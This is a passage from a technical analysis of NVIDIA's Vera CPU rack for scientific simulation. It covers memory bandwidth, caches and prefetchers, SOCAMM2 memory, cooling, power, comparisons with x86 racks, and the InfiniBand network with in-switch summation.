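On these assumptions, Vera has a higher performance limit than Granite Rapids for any program that does fewer than about 11 FLOPs per byte. Grid programs typically do about one or fewer, well within this range. The model ignores delays and assumes perfect vector code, but it works well for simple memory-bound programs. On MG, a NAS benchmark that solves equations on a series of finer and coarser grids, Vera was 2.52 times as fast as Grace, close to its 2.42-fold advantage in sustained bandwidth.

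If the earlier weather grid of 1,000 by 1,000 columns has 60 layers, and the program moves 50 eight-byte numbers per box in each time step, it moves 24 GB per step. Vera needs at least 22 milliseconds to move that much data, Granite Rapids 43 and Turin 72. With five-second steps, a one-day forecast takes 17,280 steps, so moving the data would take a little over 6 minutes on one Vera, 12.5 on Granite Rapids and almost 21 on Turin. A real model would take longer, since it also does arithmetic and may read the same data several times per step.

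Most simulations contain both memory-bound and compute-bound work. Suppose a program spends 70% of its time on memory-bound loops and 30% on compute-bound ones. Doubling the memory bandwidth cuts the total time to 65% of the original, a speedup of about 1.5. Doubling the arithmetic speed cuts it only to 85%, a speedup of about 1.2.

Programmers can also raise the number of FLOPs per byte. Storing numbers in 4 bytes instead of 8 halves the memory traffic, if the results are still accurate enough at the lower precision. Merging two loops that read the same list lets the processor fetch it once instead of twice. Either change can speed up a memory-bound program on any of these chips.

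### Caches and prefetchers

Each Olympus core has a 96-kilobyte first-level data cache and a 64-kilobyte first-level instruction cache. An ordinary load from the first-level data cache takes four cycles, according to NVIDIA's optimization guide. If the data isn't there, the core checks its private 2-megabyte second-level cache, then the 164-megabyte third-level cache that all the cores share, and finally main memory.

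The third-level cache is spread across the chip. ServeTheHome describes four clusters joined by the mesh, each with 22 cores and 41 megabytes of the cache. The mesh can carry data about 2.8 times as fast as main memory can supply it, so it is unlikely to slow down a program that streams data from memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* notes that the third-level cache is smaller than those on the largest Intel and AMD chips. Vera's second-level cache totals 176 megabytes, slightly more than its third-level cache.

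Cache size matters more when a program runs on many processors. The weather grid above needs 24 GB per step, far too much for any of these caches. Dividing the grid among 192 processors leaves 125 MB for each, which would fit in Vera's third-level cache. Memory bandwidth would then hardly matter, and the network would probably become the main limit.

Even a perfect cache can't help the first time a program needs a piece of data. Processors therefore use prefetchers, circuits that guess which data the program will need next and fetch it early. Olympus has five kinds:

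- The stream prefetcher detects a program moving steadily through memory, as the triad does, and fetches the data ahead of it.
- Spatial prefetchers usually learn which parts of a small region a program tends to use together. When the program enters a similar region, they fetch the same parts.
- An indirect prefetcher handles addresses that depend on data the program has just loaded.
- The graph prefetcher also follows such dependencies. NVIDIA designed it for programs that read a position from one list and then look up that position in another.
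- The correlated-miss prefetcher remembers a sequence of addresses that were missing from the cache. When the sequence starts again, it fetches the rest.

Irregular simulations contain many of the two-step lookups that the graph prefetcher targets. In a simulation of air around a car, for example, the grid cells may be irregular, small near the car and large far from it. The program keeps a list of each cell's neighbors, reads a neighbor's number from the list, and then fetches that neighbor's pressure. An ordinary prefetcher can load upcoming parts of the list early, but it can't use the cell numbers in the list to locate the pressures. The graph prefetcher reads those numbers and fetches the pressures too. ServeTheHome's writer knew of no similar prefetcher from AMD or Intel.

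The correlated-miss prefetcher strongly affected Moore and colleagues' latency test. They filled a region of memory with a randomly ordered chain of entries, each giving the location of the next. The core can't request an entry until the previous one arrives, so the time per step should match the delay of whichever cache or memory holds the region. On Turin and Granite Rapids, the time jumped each time the region outgrew a cache. On Vera, it stayed near the first-level cache's delay well after the region had outgrown that cache, then rose gradually.

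After a warm-up run, the test follows the same random chain many times. The researchers concluded that the prefetcher had recorded the chain and was replaying it. Grace showed a similar effect, but only once the memory region was larger than the second-level cache. The true latencies of Vera's first two caches remain unmeasured because the researchers couldn't switch off individual prefetchers.

The result can still help predict simulation speed. Many solvers visit the cells of an irregular grid in the same order hundreds of times, so they could benefit in the same way. A neutron simulation gains much less, because its random paths don't repeat. Vera had the shortest time per step of the four chips for regions up to 128 MiB.

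### Large data sets with irregular access

Vera's advantage disappears when the data is much larger than the caches and the prefetchers can't predict the next address. For regions above 512 MiB, Moore and colleagues measured higher main-memory latency on Vera than on any of the other three chips.

Memory can have both high latency and high bandwidth because a processor can have many requests in progress at once. If each request takes 150 nanoseconds and returns a 64-byte block, Vera must keep about 2,550 requests in progress, or 29 per core, to sustain 1,088.2 GB/s. A simple loop over a list can supply that many because the core and its prefetchers can predict the coming addresses. In a chain of dependent lookups, each core has only one request in progress and receives about 0.4 GB/s. If it uses only one 8-byte number from each block, seven-eighths of that bandwidth is wasted.

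In its datasheet, NVIDIA claims 40% lower "loaded peak latency" than traditional CPUs. This can be consistent with the Bristol result because loaded latency is the delay when many cores are using memory at the same time and requests have to queue. A chip with more bandwidth can clear the queue faster, even if a single request takes longer on an otherwise idle chip. The loaded figure is more relevant to a simulation that keeps every core busy, although it is NVIDIA's own figure.

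Vera's clearest loss was on class D, the large version of the NAS benchmark CG, which Turin ran 1.22 times as fast as Vera. Vera was faster on the smaller class B. CG uses the conjugate gradient method, a common way to solve the large sets of equations that arise in fluid and heat simulations. It repeatedly multiplies a sparse matrix, a table of mostly zeros, by a list of numbers. The program stores only the nonzero entries and their positions, so it has to jump around the list.

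Moore and colleagues traced the loss to address translation. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor must convert into physical locations in memory. The operating system keeps the conversions in a table with one entry for each page, a fixed-size block of memory. Each core stores recently used entries in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). If the needed entry is missing, the core may have to read the table from memory before it can fetch the data. On class D, Vera had 0.194 TLB misses per operation and Turin had 0.0021, a ratio the researchers put at 94.5. They concluded that translation, not bandwidth, was limiting Vera.

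Page size may explain some of the difference. The list that CG reads in irregular order has 75,000 numbers in class B and 1.5 million in class D. With the Vera board's 64-kilobyte pages, the small list takes about 10 pages and the large one 183. An x86 system with 2-megabyte pages would need only about 6 for the large list. NVIDIA's *Operating System Settings*, a guide for Grace, says that larger pages reduce TLB misses for programs that use a lot of memory. If a solver slows down on Vera, larger pages are therefore worth trying before concluding that the memory is the cause, though they may not recover the whole loss.

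### Low-power memory on removable modules

Vera gets its bandwidth from LPDDR5X, a type of memory developed for phones and laptops. LPDDR5X runs at a lower voltage than the DDR5 in ordinary servers, but it needs short wires to reach high speeds, so manufacturers have usually soldered it in place. Vera instead uses SOCAMM2 modules, small boards pressed flat against the circuit board next to the processor. Each Vera has eight modules, and each module provides four of the 32 memory channels and a peak of about 154 GB/s, compared with about 51 GB/s for a DDR5-6400 module.

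NVIDIA says a full set of Vera's memory modules draws 30 to 40 watts, compared with more than 100 for ordinary DDR5 and more than 200 for a full set of MRDIMMs. An x86 server that matches Vera's bandwidth may therefore use considerably more power. These figures imply a larger saving than NVIDIA's datasheet, which puts Vera's memory power at half that of DDR5. A saving of 60 watts over DDR5 would equal 13% of the power of a Vera running at its 450-watt limit, or 24% at 250 watts.

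The main drawback of Vera's memory is its capacity, which ranges from 256 GB to 1.5 TB per CPU, or about 3 to 17 GB per core. That is enough for most grid simulations, which can also spread their data over more processors. An x86 server processor with twelve 256 GB modules has 3 TB, which may suit programs that need a very large data set in one place. Vera can add memory through CXL, a standard for attaching memory over the same connectors as other devices, but that memory is slower to access.

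SOCAMM2 modules are much easier to repair than soldered memory because a technician can replace a failed module without discarding the processor or the board. A computing center can also buy the modules from several manufacturers. According to StorageReview, AMD plans to use them too, with LPDDR5X memory, in a Venice variant called Verano.

Phone memory also needs stronger error protection for scientific use. A stray particle can flip a bit, and in a simulation that runs for weeks on thousands of cores, one wrong number can spoil the result without anyone noticing. Vera's memory therefore has error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware detect errors and repair the common ones. NVIDIA's white paper also describes ways to repair faulty locations permanently, stop using damaged pages, and route data around a failing channel.

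Buyers may find the memory harder to get than to use. In June 2026, the research firm TrendForce reported that NVIDIA had cut the memory on its Vera Rubin modules, which combine the CPU with GPUs. TechNews' *NVIDIA 下調 Vera CPU 搭載容量，凸顯 LPDRAM 供給缺口難弭平與中長期需求上揚趨勢* (2026) reports that the capacity was halved. Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls* attributes the cut to the limited supply that memory makers had provisionally allocated to NVIDIA for 2027, not to weaker demand. The CPU rack uses the same type of memory module, SOCAMM2, though the TrendForce report doesn't show that the rack will get less memory. Production was growing by the fall. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix ramps up SOCAMM2 as material shortages push up PCB prices*, reports that SK Hynix was ordering more circuit boards for SOCAMM2, while material shortages were making the boards more expensive.

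Choosing an x86 server doesn't avoid the memory shortage. Tom's Hardware reported a price of $3,399 for 128 GB of DDR5 in *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*. At that rate, 1.5 TB would cost about $41,000, though server modules are priced separately. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that the shortage had tripled the cost of CPU nodes with a lot of memory and that some manufacturers had raised prices months after signing contracts. A computing center comparing Vera with x86 therefore needs firm quotes that include the memory, and a contract that holds the seller to them.

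## How 192 processors fit in one rack

NVIDIA builds the rack from flat trays that slide into a cabinet like drawers. Each tray is one rack unit (1U, or 1.75 inches) high and holds eight Vera processors, solid-state storage and management electronics. The rack therefore needs 24 trays to hold 192 processors.

Compact SOCAMM2 memory modules help fit eight server processors into each thin tray. Each Vera uses eight modules, so a tray holds 64 and the rack 1,536. Eight x86 processors with 12 memory channels each would need at least 96 ordinary modules to use every channel.

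In NVIDIA's earlier Vera rack, which also has eight processors per tray, each tray holds up to four nodes of two processors each, according to ServeTheHome. The two processors in a node can exchange data at up to 1.8 TB/s over NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's direct link between chips. The link connects only neighboring chips, so all other traffic has to use the network. If the new rack divides its trays the same way, it has 96 nodes of 176 cores each.

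### Adding up the parts

The rack's 192 processors have 88 cores each, for a total of 16,896 cores that can run 33,792 threads. NVIDIA lists the rack's memory as "approximately 300TB", or 1.56 TB per processor, which is slightly more than the 1.5 TB maximum it lists for a Vera. Rounding probably explains the difference, since eight 192 GB modules make 1,536 GB per processor, or 295 TB for the rack. Every processor therefore seems to come with the maximum memory.

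The peak memory bandwidth is:

1,228.8 GB/s × 192 processors = 235.9 TB/s

NVIDIA's figure of "more than 200TB/s" is somewhat cautious. If all 192 processors sustained the 1,088 GB/s that Moore and colleagues measured on one, the total would be 209 TB/s, though that extrapolates from a single chip.

Data in another node's memory has to come over the much slower network, so a simulation benefits from the rack's full memory bandwidth only if it spreads its data evenly and each processor works mostly on data in its own memory. In that ideal case, the 192 processors could read the rack's entire memory in about 1.3 seconds.

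The rack also has 1 petabyte (1,000 TB) of storage, or about 42 TB per tray. One use is checkpointing, in which a long simulation regularly saves its state so it can restart after a failure. The drives could hold three copies of everything in memory. If a tray fails, the checkpoints on its drives are unavailable, so a computing center would usually copy some checkpoints to a separate storage system.

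### Parts from a GPU rack

The Vera CPU rack reuses the chassis, power distribution and cooling of the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's main AI system, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs. Both racks follow MGX, an open set of rack designs that manufacturers can build from standard parts. NVIDIA says more than 80 companies supply the MGX ecosystem.

MGX racks share many parts besides the metal frame. NVIDIA's list includes the power shelves, the pipes that distribute coolant, the couplings that let a technician disconnect a tray without draining the system, and the containers that catch leaks. The trays also plug into the same kind of busbar, a thick metal conductor that runs up the rack and replaces individual power cables.

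A data center that already has NVL72 racks can skip most of the planning, because the CPU rack fits into the same floor layout and connects to the same power and coolant supplies. Staff can stock one set of spare couplings and power shelves for both racks, and they already know how to service the trays. NVIDIA says its earlier CPU rack stays within the NVL72's planning limits, so operators can add CPU capacity quickly.

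A university with an air-cooled machine room saves much less. It would have to install coolant pipes and pumps, and probably a bigger power supply, before it could run its first rack. Manufacturers sell air-cooled Vera servers with one or two processors, which may suit the university better even though they take up more space per processor.

### Cooling

The processors in one tray give off up to 3.6 kilowatts of heat, more than a large electric space heater, in a space less than two inches high. Cooling all 192 processors at their highest power setting would take about 7 cubic meters of air per second if the air warmed by 10°C. Water absorbs far more heat per unit of volume, so about 2 liters per second would be enough for the same temperature rise.

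In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant runs through metal plates pressed against the chips and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit. There the heat passes into a separate loop of facility water, which takes it out of the building. NVIDIA says that the coolant can be de-ionized water or PG25, a mixture of water and propylene glycol, and that it can last up to ten years in a closed loop.

MGX racks accept coolant at up to 45°C. In NVIDIA's layout, the facility water arrives at the distribution unit at 41°C and cools the rack's own coolant to 45°C. Outside air can cool the facility water to 41°C if the air is a few degrees cooler than that. Tom's Hardware gives the practical limit as about 100°F (38°C) under normal conditions. Below that temperature, the data center can use dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. It doesn't need to evaporate water or run chillers, the refrigeration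 machines that otherwise use much of a cooling system's electricity. NVIDIA claims that using 45°C coolant instead of 35°C saves enough power to run up to 10% more NVL72 racks.

Tom's Hardware points out that Texas and Virginia, where many US data centers are, can exceed 100°F in summer, so sites there would need some backup cooling even with warm coolant. A climate center in northern Germany should rarely need it.

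### Power

NVIDIA's datasheet gives no power figure for a whole rack. At 250 to 450 watts each, the 192 processors would draw between 48 and 86 kilowatts. By NVIDIA's figures, their memory would add 6 to 8 kilowatts if the processor's power limit doesn't already include it. Storage, network equipment and losses in power conversion would add to the total. A rack at the highest setting might therefore draw around 100 kilowatts, but a buyer would need the manufacturer's figure before ordering electrical work.

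At that level, the CPU rack would draw well under what its power equipment can supply. The MGX design includes liquid-cooled busbars for up to 5,000 amps, or about 250 kilowatts at roughly 50 volts, a common level in such racks. Spheron, a cloud company, relays an estimate of 190 to 230 kilowatts for the NVL72 GPU rack, but warns that the figure comes from a single source and that NVIDIA hasn't confirmed it. If the estimate is right, the CPU rack draws about half as much.

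Even 100 kilowatts per rack is a lot for an older machine room, which may supply only 10 or 20. Supermicro offers cooling distribution units that handle up to 1.8 megawatts, enough for about 18 such racks. A buyer of one or two racks would want a much smaller unit or a share of an existing one.

MGX racks also contain capacitors that smooth sudden changes in power demand. AI training causes these swings because thousands of GPUs start and stop work together. Simulations can cause them too, for example when all the cores pause while the program writes a checkpoint.

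### The earlier rack with 256 processors

The Vera rack that NVIDIA announced in March has 32 processor trays instead of 24. It holds 256 processors in a cabinet 48 rack units high, and NVIDIA lists up to 400 TB of memory and 300 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Multiplying the bandwidth per processor by 256 gives 315 TB/s, so NVIDIA rounded down here too.

It is unclear why the scientific rack has 64 fewer processors. The chip itself doesn't require the lower number, since HPE plans to pack Vera much more tightly. Its blades hold up to 16 processors each, and 40 blades fit in one Cray rack, for a total of 640 processors and 56,320 cores. The blades, which HPE expects to deliver in 2027, go into its own supercomputer cabinet, not an MGX rack, so the two processor counts are not for equal amounts of space.

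To suit their different uses, the 256-processor rack has Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's version of Ethernet for data centers, while the new one has InfiniBand. In the Ethernet rack, the switches sit in the middle and connect to the trays through prefabricated bundles of copper cable at the back. Each node spreads its traffic over several switches in lanes of 200 gigabits per second and can reach any other node through a single layer of switches. Optical ports at the front connect to other racks, including the GPU racks whose AI models send work to the CPUs.

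The earlier rack also relies on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor cores. It handles security, storage traffic and management, leaving Vera's cores free for customers' programs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* (2026) lists 74 of these cards, while NVIDIA's own specifications suggest 64, or one for every four processors. The cards are particularly useful to a cloud company that runs code written by AI agents. ServerNews' *Supermicro представила стойку с 256 процессорами NVIDIA Vera на жидкостном охлаждении* (2026) reports that the card in Supermicro's version can isolate an out-of-control agent within milliseconds, and that customers can choose an 800-volt direct-current supply, with batteries in place of the usual backup power system.

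The two racks also differ in memory. NVIDIA recommends only 200 TB for the 256-processor rack, which is half its maximum and gives each core about 9 GB. The scientific rack has 300 TB, roughly twice as much per core. A group whose simulations need less should ask whether it can order smaller modules, since memory is scarce and may be a large part of the price.

### More cores or more bandwidth

x86 manufacturers can fit more cores into a rack than NVIDIA does. heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera* made this objection in March, using Supermicro's "Twin" servers as the example. These put two servers with two processors each into one rack unit, so 40 units hold 160 processors. With AMD's EPYC 9965, which has 192 compact Zen 5c cores, the rack has 30,720 cores. Intel's largest chip, with 288 small cores, would bring the total to 46,080.

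heise online was writing about the 256-processor rack, and the objection is stronger against the new one. The AMD rack has 36% more cores than the earlier Vera rack but 82% more than the scientific rack. Most of that difference comes from how much of the cabinet each design fills with processors. In a single rack unit, AMD's lead is only 9%.

The table below compares the three racks. heise online doesn't give the AMD rack's memory bandwidth, so the table assumes 12 channels of DDR5-6400 per processor, the same as for the 128-core Turin. It also assumes that a Zen 5c core can do as much arithmetic per cycle as the Zen 5 core described earlier. All the figures are theoretical limits.

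| | Vera, scientific rack | Vera, March rack | AMD EPYC 9965, heise online's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 192 | 256 | 160 |
| Rack units filled with processors | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| Cores | 16,896 | 22,528 | 30,720 |
| Cores per filled rack unit | 704 | 704 | 768 |
| Peak memory bandwidth per core, GB/s | 14.0 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| Peak memory bandwidth, all processors, TB/s | 236 | 315 | 98 |
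| Peak FLOPs per cycle, all cores | 405,504 | 540,672 | 983,040 |
| Processor power at the upper limit, kW | 86 | 115 | 80 |

The AMD power figure is 160 times 500 watts. heise online gives 75 kilowatts, apparently a slip.

NVIDIA responds to the objection by saying that its cores are faster and get more data. It claims up to 14 GB/s of memory bandwidth per core, about three times as much as traditional CPUs. The lead again depends on which chip NVIDIA compares Vera with. Vera's peak bandwidth per core is 2.9 times that of a 128-core Turin and 4.4 times that of the 192-core chip in heise online's rack, but only 1.6 times that of a 96-core Intel chip with fast MRDIMM memory.

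A Vera core can also use much more than an equal share of memory bandwidth when other cores are using little. Tom's Hardware gives a limit of 80 GB/s for one core. The Bristol measurements are consistent with that limit, with 12 active cores averaging about 60 GB/s each. The extra bandwidth helps in parts of a simulation where only a few cores have work to do.

The scientific rack has 2.4 times the peak memory bandwidth of the AMD rack and little more than half the cores. A weather model limited by memory bandwidth could run considerably faster on it, while AMD's extra cores would mostly wait for data. This applies only if the simulation is too big for the third-level caches, which hold about 31 GB in total across the 192 Vera processors.

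For compute-bound programs, the AMD rack has the advantage instead. At the same clock speed, it could do 2.4 times as many FLOPs per second as the Vera rack. The real gap is probably smaller, because AMD's cores are likely to run at lower clock speeds when all of them are busy. Sharing 500 watts among 192 cores leaves 2.6 watts for each, compared with up to 5.1 for a Vera core.

NVIDIA says Vera runs the kinds of software that AI agents use, such as compilers and scripts, up to 1.5 times as fast per core as competing x86 chips, and it later raised the figure to 1.8. This claim is harder to apply to simulations. To match the AMD rack on many small independent jobs, each core in the scientific rack would have to be 1.82 times as fast as an AMD core, which is about NVIDIA's highest figure. Each core in the 256-processor rack would have to be only 1.36 times as fast.

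NVIDIA also says the 256-processor rack has "over 4x the capacity" of x86 racks. The comparison can't be with a rack like heise online's, which has more cores than NVIDIA's. A quarter of the NVIDIA rack's 22,528 cores is about 5,600, or 44 processors with 128 cores each, which is closer to an ordinary air-cooled rack. The sixfold gain in throughput that Tom's Hardware reports from NVIDIA's presentation may rest on the same comparison, since four times the capacity at 1.5 times the speed gives six times the throughput. An operator replacing old air-cooled racks might see gains of that size, but one choosing between two new liquid-cooled racks probably wouldn't.

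## The InfiniBand network between processors

The speed of a simulation that uses the whole rack depends on how quickly the processors can exchange data, as well as on core count and total memory bandwidth. Most of that data crosses the InfiniBand network. Exchanging edge values with neighbors and adding up totals across the machine strain the network in different ways.

### Swapping edges

Suppose a program simulates the air in a large box and gives each processor a cube of it, 200 cells on a side, or 8 million cells. Before each step, the processor fetches from its neighbors the layer of cells just beyond each face. The six layers of 200 by 200 cells total 240,000 cells, or 3% of the number in the cube.

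With 64 times as many processors, each cube is 50 cells on a side. It contains 125,000 cells and needs 15,000 from its neighbors, or 12%. Halving the side divides the volume by eight but the surface by only four, so the share doubles. Some numerical methods use values from two or three cells away, which makes the share two or three times as large.

Programs can hide part of this communication time. Cells inside a cube don't need values from neighboring cubes during a single step, so the processor can send its own edge values, compute the interior while the messages travel, and finish the outer cells afterwards. This works only while the interior takes longer than the messages, so it helps least with small cubes.

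### How Quantum-X800 moves data

An InfiniBand network consists of adapters, which connect each node to a cable, and switches, which pass messages from one cable to another. Quantum-X800 is NVIDIA's 800-gigabit generation of InfiniBand. NVIDIA lists two adapters for it, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9. The largest Quantum-X800 switches have 144 ports, each carrying 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second.

One such switch could connect the whole rack, if the rack has 96 nodes with one port each. Larger systems need several switches, which engineers often arrange as a fat tree. In a two-level fat tree, each lower switch connects 72 of its ports to adapters and the other 72 to upper switches, so the links going up can carry everything the nodes send. Each upper switch has 144 ports and can link 144 lower switches, which allows 144 × 72 = 10,368 adapters, the maximum in NVIDIA's switch manual. That would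 be enough for 108 racks of 96 nodes, and no message would need to cross more than three switches.

The standard 144-port model is air-cooled, which is awkward beside a fully liquid-cooled rack. Dell also lists the Q3300-LD, a Quantum-X800 switch that uses only liquid cooling.

InfiniBand's short delays come partly from remote direct memory access (RDMA). On an ordinary network, a processor core typically copies outgoing data into the operating system's buffers, and a core at the other end copies it out. With RDMA, the program first registers a block of memory with the adapter. To send its edge values, a core writes a short request giving their location, length and destination. The adapter reads the values straight from memory and sends them, and the receiving adapter writes them into the other program's memory. Meanwhile, the cores can keep working on the interior of a cube.

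Scientists rarely write these requests themselves. Their programs call MPI (Message Passing Interface), a standard library for exchanging messages, and MPI uses RDMA underneath. MPI also has to match each arriving message with the part of the program that is waiting for it. According to NVIDIA, hardware in its previous generation, Quantum-2, already did this matching, so the cores have less to do.

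InfiniBand also avoids losing data when the network is busy, because a sender transmits only when the next switch has room. Ordinary Ethernet discards packets when its buffers overflow, and they have to be sent again. Quantum-X800 can route packets around busy links, which should help most with Fourier transforms, where each processor sends data to many others at about the same time.

### Network bandwidth for each processor

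Horizon, the new supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), is the clearest indication of how much of this bandwidth a Vera gets. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 4,752 nodes with two Vera processors each. Each node has a 400-gigabit InfiniBand connection, half the full port speed, and the fat tree has enough links for every node to use its full 400 gigabits at once.

That works out to 50 GB/s per node in each direction, or 25 GB/s per processor. The Vera that Moore and colleagues tested sustained 1,088.2 GB/s from its own memory, about 44 times as much. Putting neighboring regions on the two processors in the same node therefore helps, because those processors can communicate over their much faster direct link.

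NVIDIA's rack could have faster network connections than Horizon does. Each Vera has 88 lanes of PCIe Gen 6, and 16 of them can carry about 128 GB/s in each direction, enough for an 800-gigabit adapter. With one such adapter per processor, local memory would still be 11 times as fast as the network. The adapters would also need 192 switch ports, too many for one switch. Horizon's GPU nodes have two 800-gigabit connections each, four times the bandwidth of its Vera nodes, so TACC evidently didn't think its CPU users needed as much.

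The next table estimates how the cube example would run with Horizon's network. It assumes that each cell requires 400 bytes of memory traffic per step and each edge cell requires 40 bytes of network traffic. It also assumes that every exchange has a fixed delay of 1 microsecond, a round number for illustration, and that the program doesn't compute and communicate at the same time.

| Side of each cube, cells | Processors, relative to first row | Calculation per step, microseconds | Edge exchange per step, microseconds | Speedup |
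|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2,941 | 385 | 1 |
| 100 | 8 | 368 | 97 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 64 | 46 | 25 | 47 |
| 25 | 512 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 261 |

At first, eight times as many processors make the program about seven times as fast. By the last row, half of the extra processing power goes to waste. A program that perfectly overlapped its communication with its calculation would do better, but it would still have to wait in the last row, where the exchange takes longer than the calculation. Because each message has a fixed delay, adding processors cannot make a step shorter than the time one message takes.

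The table also leaves out the caches, which speed up the calculation for small cubes but not the exchange. A real program would therefore run faster than the table suggests and spend a larger share of its time on the network.

### Adding up one number across the machine

Global sums move very little data, but processors spend a lot of time waiting for them. The conjugate-gradient method, used in the CG benchmark, repeatedly corrects an initial guess. Each correction normally requires two dot products. A dot product multiplies two long lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. Each processor can do this for its own part of the lists, but the program needs the total across all processors to calculate the size of the correction.

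In software, the processors usually combine their partial sums in pairs, as the cores within a chip can. Seven rounds can combine the sums from only 128 processors, so 192 processors need about eight. The first round can stay inside the two-processor nodes, but the other seven have to use the network. If each round takes 1 microsecond, again for illustration, the whole sum takes 8 microseconds. Faster ports would hardly help, because nearly all of that time is delay. Sending an 8-byte number takes less than a nanosecond even at 400 gigabits per second.

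SHARP, NVIDIA's method of adding numbers inside the switches, replaces the rounds with one trip up and down a tree. Each node sends its partial sum to its switch, which adds the numbers as they arrive and passes one subtotal to the next level. The switch at the top completes the sum and sends the total back down. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale*, a 2026 survey of computing inside networks, notes that the switches do this arithmetic as fast as the data comes in, and that the method considerably reduces network traffic. In a single rack with one switch, the tree has only one level, so each node sends one message and receives one.

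The switches can add 64-bit floating-point numbers, the format that scientific programs need. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) dates this support to the second generation of SHARP, and Quantum-X800 has the fourth. NVIDIA says that since the third generation, several programs can use SHARP at once without slowing each other down, which a computing center with hundreds of users would want.

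How much a solver gains depends on how much other work it does between sums. Moore and colleagues use TeaLeaf, a small program that simulates heat spreading through a material, as an example. Memory bandwidth limits its speed on one node, while dot products limit it on many nodes.

Suppose such a solver divides a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 cells among 192 Vera processors, and each cell requires 80 bytes of memory traffic per correction. The local work takes about 6 microseconds and the two sums take 16 more in software, for a total of 22. If SHARP can do each sum in 3 microseconds, the total falls to 12 and the solver runs 1.8 times as fast. With 100 times as many cells, the local work takes about 613 microseconds, and SHARP makes the solver less than 2% faster. These estimates leave out the edge exchange, which SHARP doesn't speed up.

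Programmers can get some of the same benefit without special switches. Some versions of the conjugate-gradient method combine the two dot products into a single exchange, and others start a sum early and keep computing until the total arrives. Solvers that use either method have less to gain from SHARP.

### Measurements of SHARP

NVIDIA says SHARP will help scientists finish complex simulations faster by reducing the time processors spend coordinating, but it gives no figure. It is no more specific on its InfiniBand switch page, where it promises "significantly faster speeds" and less work for the CPU.

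In 2016 Mellanox, the InfiniBand company that developed SHARP and that NVIDIA bought in 2020, published timings of the sum alone on its 100-gigabit generation. Adding up one 8-byte number from each of 128 computers took 6.01 microseconds in software and 2.83 with SHARP, which was about 2.1 times as fast. The software version needs seven rounds, so each round took a little under a microsecond, close to the figure in the examples above.

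Researchers at Ohio State University later tested the second generation of SHARP on Frontera, an older TACC supercomputer. On 7,861 nodes, global sums ran up to about five times as fast as in software. A larger gain on a larger machine makes sense, because software needs 13 rounds for that many nodes, while the tree of switches grows by only a level or two. A Vera rack is closer in size to the Mellanox test, so a factor of two seems a better guess than five.

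Both tests timed an isolated operation, so their results are an upper limit on what a whole program can gain. If a program spends 10% of its time on global sums, making them twice as fast shortens the run by 5%. Even if the sums took no time, the program would run only 1.11 times as fast. SHARP may make no noticeable difference to weather models that rarely need global sums.

NVIDIA's main market for SHARP is AI training, where thousands of GPUs each produce a long list of numbers that the network has to add together. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* argues that these long lists have made arithmetic in switches practical, because the arithmetic adds little delay compared with the time it takes to send the data. In the 1980s, designers tried to combine individual memory operations inside the network, and the hardware became too complex. The argument about long lists doesn't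 apply to a dot product, which sends one number per processor, so a solver benefits only because it needs fewer rounds of communication.

### Slingshot and Ethernet

InfiniBand's main rival in large scientific machines is Slingshot, a network developed by Cray, which HPE bought in 2019. Slingshot builds on Ethernet, so it can connect directly to ordinary Ethernet equipment. Slingshot machines typically use a dragonfly layout, in which switches form tightly connected groups that link directly to one another. This requires fewer long cables than a fat tree, but programs may have to compete for the links between groups.

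Slingshot's switches also contain arithmetic hardware that, according to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale*, speeds up operations in which one node directly reads or changes a number in another node's memory. Slingshot probably makes the most sense for laboratories that already run it and have adapted their software to it. A new customer has less reason to prefer it, and even HPE now offers Quantum-X800 on its latest Cray system. Los Alamos chose that Cray system with Quantum-X800 for three coming supercomputers, including Veritas, which NVIDIA says will have about 1,150 standalone Vera processors alongside its GPU nodes.

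Fair comparisons of Slingshot and InfiniBand are hard to find because the machines around them usually differ too. For example, *On the performance of two-sided MPI, MPI-3 RMA and SHMEM* (2024) tested a particle simulation on two generations of Slingshot and on FDR InfiniBand, which is several generations older than Quantum-X800. The three machines also had different processors. A test like this can help programmers choose how to send messages, but it can't show which network is the better purchase today.

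Many companies make standard Ethernet switches, and most data centers already have people who know how to run them, while InfiniBand buyers depend almost entirely on NVIDIA. Modern Ethernet can also use RDMA, and networks such as NVIDIA's own Spectrum-X are designed to prevent the congestion that makes ordinary Ethernet slow for simulations. Ethernet should be good enough for a group that runs hundreds of small simulations, each on a single node, as it is for the AI agents in NVIDIA's 256-processor rack.

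Ethernet may also get better at global sums. *EPIC* (2026) proposes a way to perform such operations inside Ethernet switches. Until such methods reach ordinary products, InfiniBand has an advantage for solvers that need frequent global sums.

InfiniBand also has a long record in scientific computing. According to NVIDIA figures in ICTbusiness' *NVIDIA Powers Most of the World's Fastest Supercomputers*, the company's networks connect 376 of the 500 fastest supercomputers, the vast majority through InfiniBand. Many of those machines are for AI, and the count doesn't measure speed. Still, such wide use means that the common MPI libraries have been tuned for InfiniBand for years, so a center that buys the Vera rack is unlikely to be the first to run its programs on this kind of network.

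### Results from more than one node

No published test seems to show how a simulation performs across several Vera nodes. Moore and colleagues had one processor, so they couldn't test the link between two. The Los Alamos results that NVIDIA has published for a heat-transfer simulation also compare single processors. TACC says a Vera node is about twice as fast as a node with two Grace processors, but that also compares individual nodes.

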